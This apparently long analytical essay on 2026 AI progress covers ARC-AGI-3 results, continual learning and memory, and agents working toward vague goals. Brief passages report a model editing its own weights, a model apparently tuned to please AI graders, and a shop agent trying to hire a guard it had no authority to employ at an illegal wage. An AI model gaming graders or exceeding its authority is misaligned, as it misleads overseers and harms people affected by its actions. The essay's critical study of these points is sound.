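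The boundary between model and harness is harder to draw when the model builds its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then one to handle fights with guards, and later one for moving patrols. People had supplied the ability to run code, but Astra produced everything specific to the game. The winners of the June competition reported something similar with a far smaller model, which did better when it could improvise than when they gave it handmade tools. *Continual Harness* describes a harness that goes further, in which the model saves reusable skills and rewrites its own prompt as it plays. Karten had evaluated it on two Pokémon games before using it on ARC-AGI-3.

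PRO-LONG results are still a poor comparison with human results, as ARC Prize points out, because the human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad. An agent that has written its own copy of a game can try thousands of moves in it without adding to its move count. But the copy is only useful if the agent has already worked out the rules correctly, which is the ability ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test.

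### What the Astra result refutes

Astra learned the rules of dozens of private games in fewer moves than the median human player needed. It also had to infer the goal of each game, so it was doing more than following instructions. In March, a sceptic could have argued that language models only recombine what they have practised, and that they need far more trial and error than a person to learn anything else. The second claim now looks wrong for worlds of this kind. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet had said in advance that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

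The first half is harder to refute, because Astra may have practised on similar games. The method that made the older puzzles a poor test would work here too. A developer could have a model generate thousands of small grid games, using the 25 public games as examples, and reward it for winning them. ARC Prize calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount it, but can't inspect what a company trains on. Its analysis of Astra doesn't address whether the model practised this way.

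Three companies passed 97% within ten weeks of one another. Such a fast rise fits this suspicion, but it fits general progress equally well, since leading models were improving at many other things at the time. The strongest evidence against a purely trained-in skill is the July experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score through two ordinary settings. Much of the ability was already there, but the test conditions had hidden it. However, the model scored only 38.3%, and on public games, so the experiment can't explain how Astra reached 99.9% on private ones.

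An agent that had practised on similar games would still be adapting if it learned the rules of an unseen one in a few dozen moves. People who grew up with video games presumably had an advantage at the test centre too. But adaptation after such practice is narrower, and it gives less reason to expect the same performance on tasks that aren't grid games.

### What it leaves open

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* called the benchmark "the lowest common denominator across novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation", and argued that real tasks make the same demands. That makes ARC-AGI-3 useful for finding weaknesses, since an agent that can't learn a grid game will probably struggle in an unfamiliar office. Passing is less informative, because office work involves difficulties that the games leave out.

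Each game is closed and deterministic. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, only a few moves are possible, and a solution exists. Suppose the studio's bank replaces its website and the invoice agent has to learn the new one. It can click around to find the statements, much as Astra would. But a payment may be missing because the bank is slow, the customer lied or the agent is looking in the wrong place, and trying again may give a different result. Some clicks send money and can't be undone. The agent also gets no signal that it has succeeded, whereas a game moves on to the next level when one is solved.

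The games also exclude nearly all knowledge of the world. The test has to do this to separate learning from remembering, but most adaptation at work means applying old knowledge to a new case. When a designer accepts posters as payment, the bookkeeper draws on what she knows about barter, tax and the designer. An agent might be better at this than at grid games because it has read so much, or it might be worse, and ARC-AGI-3 can't show which.

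Cost is another open question. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. In September, Astra needed half as many moves as a person but cost about 20 times as much to run. The foundation notes that most of the testers' pay is for their time, and that the energy their brains used would cost a fraction of a cent. The price of a given level of AI performance may well fall.

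### Tests beyond the grid

The best way to test for the suspected overfitting would be to run the same models, unchanged, in new kinds of environment. There is little independent evidence of this kind from 2026, and most of it is informal. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the Wharton prompting study, showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Because the challenge was randomised, the model couldn't have memorised the solution. But the game is a sequel, its cards have their rules printed on them, and a single win doesn't establish a success rate.

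The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, from the family that scored 100%, seemed more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept working mainly with Claude Opus 5.5. One person's impression from everyday use is weak evidence, but it agrees with METR's November finding about work that needs judgement.

With several models near the maximum score, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer rank the leaders, although it still separates them from smaller models. ARC Prize said in September that it was considering how its next benchmark might test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. ARC Prize's results list for late November still covers only the three existing tests. Innovation will be much harder to score than a grid game, because the designers can't set a baseline in advance by counting the moves a person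 needs.

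## Keeping what was learned: memory and continual learning

Astra worked out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as it played, but its weights did not change. Whatever it had learned was in its context and notes. Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing what was known before. Of the ten abilities Hendrycks and colleagues list, long-term memory storage is the closest to continual learning, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

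The need for it comes up in ordinary work. Suppose that on Monday, while reconciling the studio's April accounts, the agent proposes asking Lindqvist for €45 that a bank has again deducted from a transfer. The bookkeeper replies, "Don't chase Lindqvist for bank charges. Our contract says we pay them." On Friday she asks the agent to draft reminders to every customer with an unpaid balance, and the invoice list shows Lindqvist owing €45. A human assistant would leave Lindqvist out, and a good one would also check the other contracts before writing to anyone else about a small shortfall.

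### Three places to keep a correction

| Place | How the correction gets there | How long it lasts | What it costs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context window | The bookkeeper types it and the harness adds it to the conversation. | Until the session ends or the harness removes it | The model processes it again with every query, unless the server can reuse earlier computation. | The window fills up, or the model overlooks one line among thousands. |
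| External notes or a database | The agent, the harness or the user writes it down. | Until somebody deletes it | Storage is nearly free, but finding and reading notes uses tokens. | Nobody writes the note, the agent doesn't find it, or it goes out of date. |
| Weights | A developer trains the model on it. | Until later training overwrites it | Computing time for the training, then new tests of the changed model | The model loses other abilities, or applies the correction where it doesn't belong. |

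*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds a fourth place, the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. For the studio's purposes, they belong with the context that produced them.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of agents' learning, puts all of this into one formula:

```
(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)
```

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for everything the harness keeps, *e* for the latest experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into a change. In most current agents, U changes *s* but not θ. An external note therefore affects the agent only through the context window. It affects Friday's reminders only if the harness puts it into Friday's prompt.

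### When a run outgrows the window

If Monday's session were still open on Friday, with the whole conversation in the context window, the agent would probably apply the correction. But by then the harness may have compacted the conversation into a summary. "April reconciled; Lindqvist €45 short because of a bank charge" describes Monday's work accurately but omits the instruction.

The reasons for a decision seem especially easy to lose. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) complains that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary didn't explain why they had made it. That is one user's experience of a 2025 product, and newer models may well write better summaries. Some of the difficulty will remain, because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what its later tasks will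 be. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning, which suggests how much can depend on that choice.

Retrieval avoids the choice by keeping the full record outside the window and bringing back a few pieces when they seem relevant. A typical system converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the current request and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The bookkeeper's exact words are still stored, but the system may not retrieve them, because Friday's request is about reminders and unpaid balances, while her remark was about bank charges and a contract. A search for "Lindqvist" would find it, but the agent has no reason to search for one customer out of thirty. The system can also retrieve a piece without its context, and "we pay them" means little without the sentence before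 it.

A rule in a memory file is available for Friday's task, whatever the task is about, because the file goes into every prompt. For the same reason, the file has to stay short, and somebody has to decide that Monday's remark is worth including. The rule also has to be worded carefully. "Never chase Lindqvist" would stop the agent from pursuing an unpaid invoice for €3,900, and "ignore shortfalls of €45" would let other customers underpay. If the studio signs a new contract with Lindqvist in July, the file will contain a false rule that looks just like the true ones.

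Models don't handle that last situation very reliably. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, survey research on how models revise their beliefs and report that many struggle to change a conclusion when new information contradicts it. Another survey, *From Storage to Experience* (2026), distinguishes tests of whether an agent can retrieve a stored fact from tests of whether it can draw a general lesson from scattered events. The agent needs only the stored fact to leave Lindqvist out of the reminders, but to check the other contracts it needs the general lesson, which won't be in any filing system unless the agent or the bookkeeper has thought of it.

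### Why the weights stay fixed

The company could in principle train the model every night on the day's corrections. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities caused by later training. *Continual Learning Exam* traces the finding to 1989, when researchers showed that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned before, because the network uses the same weights for old and new tasks.

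A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how learning a new task can damage performance on an old one. For the old task, the model outputs *u* + *v* and the right answer is 10, so *u* = 5 and *v* = 5 work. For the new task, it outputs *u* alone and the right answer is 9. Training on the new task raises *u* to 9, which changes the model's answer on the old task to 14. Setting *u* = 9 and *v* = 1 would get both right, but training on the new task alone doesn't change *v*, because *v* doesn't affect the output there.

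Another obstacle is that one experience contains very little data. The bookkeeper wrote only two sentences. Training the model lightly on them barely changes its behavior. If the developer trains it on them hundreds of times, the model may learn to recite them without applying them, or start treating every shortfall as a bank charge. The sentences don't include the exceptions to the rule, which a person would fill in from general knowledge.

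Developers test a model's abilities and safety before they release it, and a careful company would have to repeat many of those tests after every update, because changing the weights can affect behaviour that has nothing to do with invoices. The company would have to test and run a separate version for each customer, or share one version among them and risk revealing the terms of Lindqvist's contract to somebody else. Mistakes are also harder to remove from a large model's weights than from a memory file, where the bookkeeper can delete a bad line, because no one can yet reliably find everything that Monday's training changed.

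### Methods that change the weights anyway

Researchers have several remedies for forgetting, and the toy model shows what each involves. With replay, the developer mixes old cases into the new training. Training then finds *u* = 9 and *v* = 1, and both answers are right, but somebody has to keep the old data. A penalty on changing important weights avoids that:

```
loss = error on new cases + λ × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²
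```

θᵢ* is the old value of weight *i*, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. In the toy model, with squared error and with λ and both importances set to 1, *u* ends up at 7, so each answer is wrong by 2. The penalty has shared out the damage. A developer can also freeze *u* and *v* and add a third weight, equal to 4, that counts only for new cases. Both answers are then right, provided that the system can tell which kind of case it has in front of it.

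Such methods already help in narrow systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested them on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the ones still in production, and the machines generate too much data to keep it all. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on new data or a separate model for each configuration. An owner can see at once if a maintenance model has forgotten something, because it has one job and a clear measure of error, but a language model has far more abilities than anyone can retest each night.

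Much recent work on language models tackles the shortage of training data by having a model write more. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Georgia Tech built a system called Synapse to do this. They invented events from 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and football results, so that no model could already know the facts. A language model turned the events into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and the researchers trained other, existing models on them. Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternative methods, and Gemma 3 scored 79.07% against 53.73%. The advantage was greatest on questions that required connecting several events. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures such as wind speeds, where looking up the answer in a database still worked better. This suggests that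 the studio should keep the €45 in a file, whatever it does about the general rule. SEAL, a 2025 system, goes further by having the model write its own training data.

Two experiments from November skip the training data. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a group led from the University of Illinois gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, a set of graded maths answers and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could try out an edit up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it. It withdrew in five of the eight reported sessions in the main protocol. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another gained 4 points, and a third made no significant difference. Every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and accumulation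 is the main thing continual learning requires. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody seems to have replicated the result yet, and the researchers want a person to approve every model changed in this way.

In the other experiment, at MIT, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A change that small could hardly have taught the model so much mathematics. It more likely brought out an ability the model already had, much as the prompt "Let's think step by step" did in 2022.

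Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident than most that catastrophic forgetting can be solved. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units of a network so that it can go on learning. The method was designed mainly for a related problem, networks that gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, and its best-known results come from networks much smaller than today's language models. It may also work in larger networks, but this has yet to be shown.

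### Do agents get better with experience?

An agent that does well on its fortieth task may have learned from the first 39 or may have been good from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by running each system twice, once letting it keep its experience from problem to problem and once making it start afresh each time.

The benchmark has six sequences of related problems, in fields from sales forecasting to poker. Each sequence has hidden regularities that the model could not have learned in training. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. The agent may make 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database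 changes, and part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

The measure of learning is:

```
gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)
```

An agent that saves 20% of its queries when it starts afresh and 40% with experience has a gain of 20/80, or 25%. That is about as good as any system did on average across the six fields:

| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
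| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole history, in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| A history that the harness compacts (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| A notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| The ten most relevant memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| The whole history, in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
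| A playbook revised after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats systems built to manage memory. Their results clearly support this for the playbook and GPT-5.4's notepad. But Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model, and the difference between Claude Code and the full history is well within the margin of error. With Sonnet, the notepad was the best at carrying old knowledge across a change in the environment, though it was slower to take in new information.

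The low top score seems more important than the ranking. A system with its whole history in the context window has lost nothing, yet it captured only a quarter of the available improvement, so storage can't be the main problem there. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep an early mistaken belief despite feedback that their answers were wrong, and on a task about disease studies the agents appeared to be misled by coincidental correlations. Better notes would not help an agent that records the wrong lesson. The maximum may also be out of reach for any learner, since nobody knows the best strategy for many of the tasks. The models date from early 2026, and stronger ones may draw better conclusions from the same history.

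*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on longer and more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a ladder of five connected assignments. In one, a chip team uses an old processor design, and the agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chip. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, patch the design, get it through a security review, and write a notice for customers. A submission passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, and failing an assignment ends the ladder. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and skills from one ladder to the next.

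The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the ladders, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the levels. Feedback after a failure and one chance to resubmit raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness.

These results are weaker evidence of learning than the benchmark's name suggests. An agent that learned nothing but had a steady 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish about 24% of the ladders and pass about 46% of the levels, close to what Opus 5 achieved. If later levels are harder, though, a flat success rate could conceal some learning. The 5.3 points are also ambiguous, since an agent would pass some levels on a second attempt even if it kept nothing from the first. Running the same system with and without its history is a better test of the narrow question of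 whether experience helps.

### Whether notes are enough

Patel argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. He spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, and they didn't improve as his human editors had. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. Even the best instructions wouldn't enable a beginner to play Charlie Parker. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he said that developers were paying to train models on individual programs such as Excel. He argued that this would be pointless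 if models were soon to learn on the job, and that if they weren't, AGI was not imminent.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described the same gap in February 2026, when he told a summit in India that models are largely "frozen" after training and can't learn continuously from experience (Gaurav, 2026). He repeated the point in April and also cited weaknesses in memory and reasoning. But he evidently doesn't expect the gap to take long to fix, because he has since moved his forecast for AGI forward to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

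Critics of Patel mostly accept that learning on the job matters but dispute how special it is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that people probably learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Models are worse at judging their own results and need more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree. He thought some ordinary fine-tuning would solve Patel's transcript problem, and that no company had yet made this easy to use. He also thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on what models already do within their context. The blogger thezvi answered in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has figured out how to make an AI do something, "it's done". A written procedure works for every later copy of the model, whereas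 each new human employee has to learn it again.

The saxophone comparison is strongest for skills that people can't put into words. Monday's correction can be written down, so a good memory file can hold it. But the bookkeeper also knows how firmly to write to each customer so that they pay without taking offence, and she might find that hard to explain even to a colleague. A model could keep a hundred of her old letters in its context and imitate them, which is more than a set of instructions provides. Patel noticed that models started making good suggestions partway through a session, after he had rewritten a few paragraphs for them, but he complained that they lost this ability by the end.

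An experiment to separate the two views would run an agent in one job for months, continuing long after its history had outgrown the context window. One version would keep notes, another would have its weights updated from its own work, and a third would start afresh each day. A new human employee would do the same job for comparison, and the job would have to include some work requiring taste or tact. If the version with notes stopped improving while the retrained version and the employee continued to improve, Patel would be right that something is missing. If the version with notes kept pace with them, external memory would be enough, at least for that job. Neither of the 2026 benchmarks comes close to this test. The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* are tens of problems long, and neither benchmark's main results include a system that updates its weights.

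### What companies have released

If saving notes counts as learning, products from the leading labs learn while in use. *Continual Learning Exam* observes that Claude Cowork and Codex have set procedures for keeping memories and skills, and that the agent can choose what to keep within those procedures. No leading lab appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change as each customer uses it.

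The closest thing on the market may be a service from Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees. According to Inc. Russia, a customer connects an open model to its own applications, collects data on the model's performance, and lets the platform retrain it automatically. Harvey and Rogo use the service to train models in the details of contract analysis and company valuation. This resembles the "janky" stage that an *AI 2027* co-author predicted in another reply to Patel, in which developers add a round of training every week and eventually every day. The founders, who have a product to sell, insist on keeping people in control of the training. Inc. Russia gives no figures for how much the retrained models improve or forget.

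## Working towards goals that are vague or open

When the agent reconciled the March invoices, it could check that it had finished because the causes it found accounted for the missing €2,145. Suppose the bookkeeper now writes, "Get our customers to pay sooner." The agent has the same records and can send mail, but no calculation will show that a reminder was too harsh. If more money arrives next month, the reminders may have worked, or one large customer may have paid on time.

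### What a check does for an agent

An agent corrects itself best when something outside the model shows that it is wrong. A failing software test usually points to the faulty behaviour, so the model can change the code and run the test again. The test result enters the model's context even if the model had not expressed any doubt.

Suppose an agent gets a task right on 30% of attempts and keeps trying until a check accepts its answer. If the check is always correct, the agent has an 83% chance of succeeding within five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). But if the check also accepts half of the wrong answers, only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, of the accepted answers are right. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that percentage, because the agent stops at the first answer that passes. If the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, only 30% of the accepted answers are right, the same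 as without a check.

Checks also affect what a model is good at, since developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can confirm. Code gets good feedback both in training and in use. Developers can also train a model to write letters by having people or other models rate the results, but these ratings are more likely to let bad work through. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant.

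### Whether automation needs exact answers

The ARC Prize Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models make automation possible in any field that meets two conditions. The underlying model must know enough about the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. This claim makes the two conditions sufficient but does not say they are necessary. The foundation still treats them as what limits automation, which it expects to reach new fields as companies pay for the necessary data and checking programs. It contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says does not depend on knowledge of the field.

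The argument is partly meant to explain "jagged intelligence". Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term in 2024 for systems that do some things extremely well and fail catastrophically at others, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. ARC Prize considers the term imprecise. In its view, models do well wherever training has covered the kind of reasoning a task needs, and poorly where it hasn't.

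OpenAI's data on its own researchers offer a partial test. In November OpenAI reported that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks without human help had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it had risen from 13% to 35%. The rates differed widely by type of work:

| Type of work | Success rate |
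| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and test environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. This second set seems to belong to a broader breakdown, so some rows may overlap.

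The bottom row counts against the claim that knowledge and exact feedback are enough. The agents did worst on code for running a model, even though such code either works or doesn't, and engineers can time it to the millisecond. ARC Prize could reply that the models may not know enough about OpenAI's systems, which are private. The 69% for communication counts against the stronger claim that exact feedback is necessary, because no program can confirm that a progress report is clear.

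These numbers don't settle the matter, though, partly because OpenAI measured its own products. In its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If it did the same in November, the vaguest tasks are missing from the table. The tasks in different rows may also differ in length and difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

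The work people still do at OpenAI fits ARC Prize's view better. According to the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. Infobae reports that some researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. According to iXBT, staff still think they are better than the agents at choosing what to investigate, but one told the company he wasn't at all sure this would last.

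### Criteria nobody states

Every request leaves out most of the requirements for an acceptable result. The bookkeeper wouldn't think to write "don't threaten anyone with court over €45", because a colleague would already know not to.

A question that spread online in February 2026 shows how a model can miss an unstated condition. Users asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, without mentioning that the car has to get there too. The company Opper put the question to 53 models once each and got the answer "walk" from 42, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. A later preprint found that the short distance influenced six open models' answers at least 8.7 times as strongly as the purpose of the trip. Newer models may get this question right simply because it became famous.

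ShellBench, released in November, tests agents on everyday tasks involving mail, calendars, receipts and chats. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases, and in another they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. An agent that plans an afternoon around a meeting and forgets the child may still have followed its instructions exactly. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

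### Aims that conflict

The studio wants to be paid sooner and to keep its customers. The instruction "Get our customers to pay sooner" includes only the first aim and doesn't specify how much goodwill the studio would give up to be paid a week earlier.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, encountered this conflict when they had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment began in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius. It had to choose stock, set prices and deal with customers by chat. Its brief, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

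Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and keep records on customers. It also had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The model, tools and instructions all changed, so the results don't show how much each contributed, but Anthropic counts compulsory procedures such as these lookups among the changes that helped most. They replaced part of the vague aim of making a profit with steps the agent could check. For example, it could use the supplier's invoice to check whether a price of $12 covered the cost.

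Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. The second agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice, even though it had been instructed to make a profit.

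Both phases used models that are now old, and the customers were colleagues who enjoyed tricking the agent. Andon Labs also has a simulated version, Vending-Bench, but Anthropic says simulations "only get you so far". In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real boutique in San Francisco with an AI shopkeeper, a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. This should be a harder test because the shop has rent to pay.

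### When to stop and when to start again

In the invoice run, the agent used the remaining difference to decide whether to continue. An agent working on a research question has no such measure, because a result can always be stronger, and a failed experiment may mean that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two open-ended research questions. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so no agent could look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect that the data in a table have changed in character since a model learned from similar data. For each question, an agent running Claude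 Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and rented computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, overcoming every technical obstacle except one bug in the harness. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

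The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then wrote a paper claiming that no such method would work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this inference "a huge leap".

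Both agents were also warned by a separate AI reviewer, to which they could send drafts and which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Its criticisms were often right. One expert complained that the traits in the personas paper looked hand-picked, and the AI reviewer had used the same word. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

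Agents therefore need more than a signal that something is wrong. A failing test concerns one piece of behaviour, and the fix is usually nearby in the code, whereas a review lists a dozen faults, the worst of which may require new data or a new idea. The agents treated the faults as roughly equally serious and fixed those that needed only a change of wording. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Because both papers were bad, it is unclear whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.

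Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing. Like the agents using Opus, which had stopped too early, it misjudged how much effort each part of the job deserved.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own solutions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have led one of them to make its negative claim. Developers have since released stronger models. Still, the researchers published the reviews and records, and a hostile grader is an unlikely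 explanation for an agent ignoring its own reviewer 15 times.

### A goal that is itself wrong

Sometimes the best response to a request is to question it. If the studio's customers pay late because the studio sends its invoices two weeks late, better reminders would only annoy them. The agent could discover the delay by comparing job and invoice dates, but the request to "get our customers to pay sooner" doesn't include an instruction to do so.

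The shop agent, Claudius, failed at this more than once. An engineer asked it to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ people, and the wage was well below California's minimum. Few human shopkeepers would know about the onion law either, but most would wonder whether they were allowed to hire a guard.

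Kirgis and colleagues connect their agents' failures to a familiar weakness of language models, their tendency to accept the premise of a request. In ordinary use, this can look like obedience. A user who asks for a better reminder letter usually wants one, and an agent that questioned every request would be exhausting to work with. The agent has to recognise, without a test to identify them, the few cases where an objection is worth the interruption.

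### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

The agents in the research experiment ran on models that were behind the leading models by autumn. In November, Ethan Mollick described in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, what the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 did with a few very open-ended requests. He chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, so his account is an expert's impression and not a controlled test.

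Some of the work was excellent on the first attempt. Mollick asked the model to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the applications that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights, and wrote six playable games. He also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the launch, so the trial doesn't show whether the agent could have run the business.

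Flaws appeared where quality was a matter of taste. Mollick asked for a fun, engaging website based on a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was an accurate but joyless 15-week course with tests. When he complained, the agent made a children's game about ringing bells. The agent also explained the rhythm of poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had noticed none of them itself.

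In another task, the model found its own research question, which was whether cheaper registration leads people to start more companies. It estimated that registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its fee from $50 to $1. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but not publishable as it stood. The paper was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had also responded to criticism by adding material.

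Mollick calls such systems "Jagged AGI", a label he first applied to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in April 2025 (Willison, 2025). He now says the unevenness is no longer about simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe. It is also harder for users to catch than a false date, which they can look up, because a dull website looks finished to anyone who doesn't have to use it.

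### The brief or the agent

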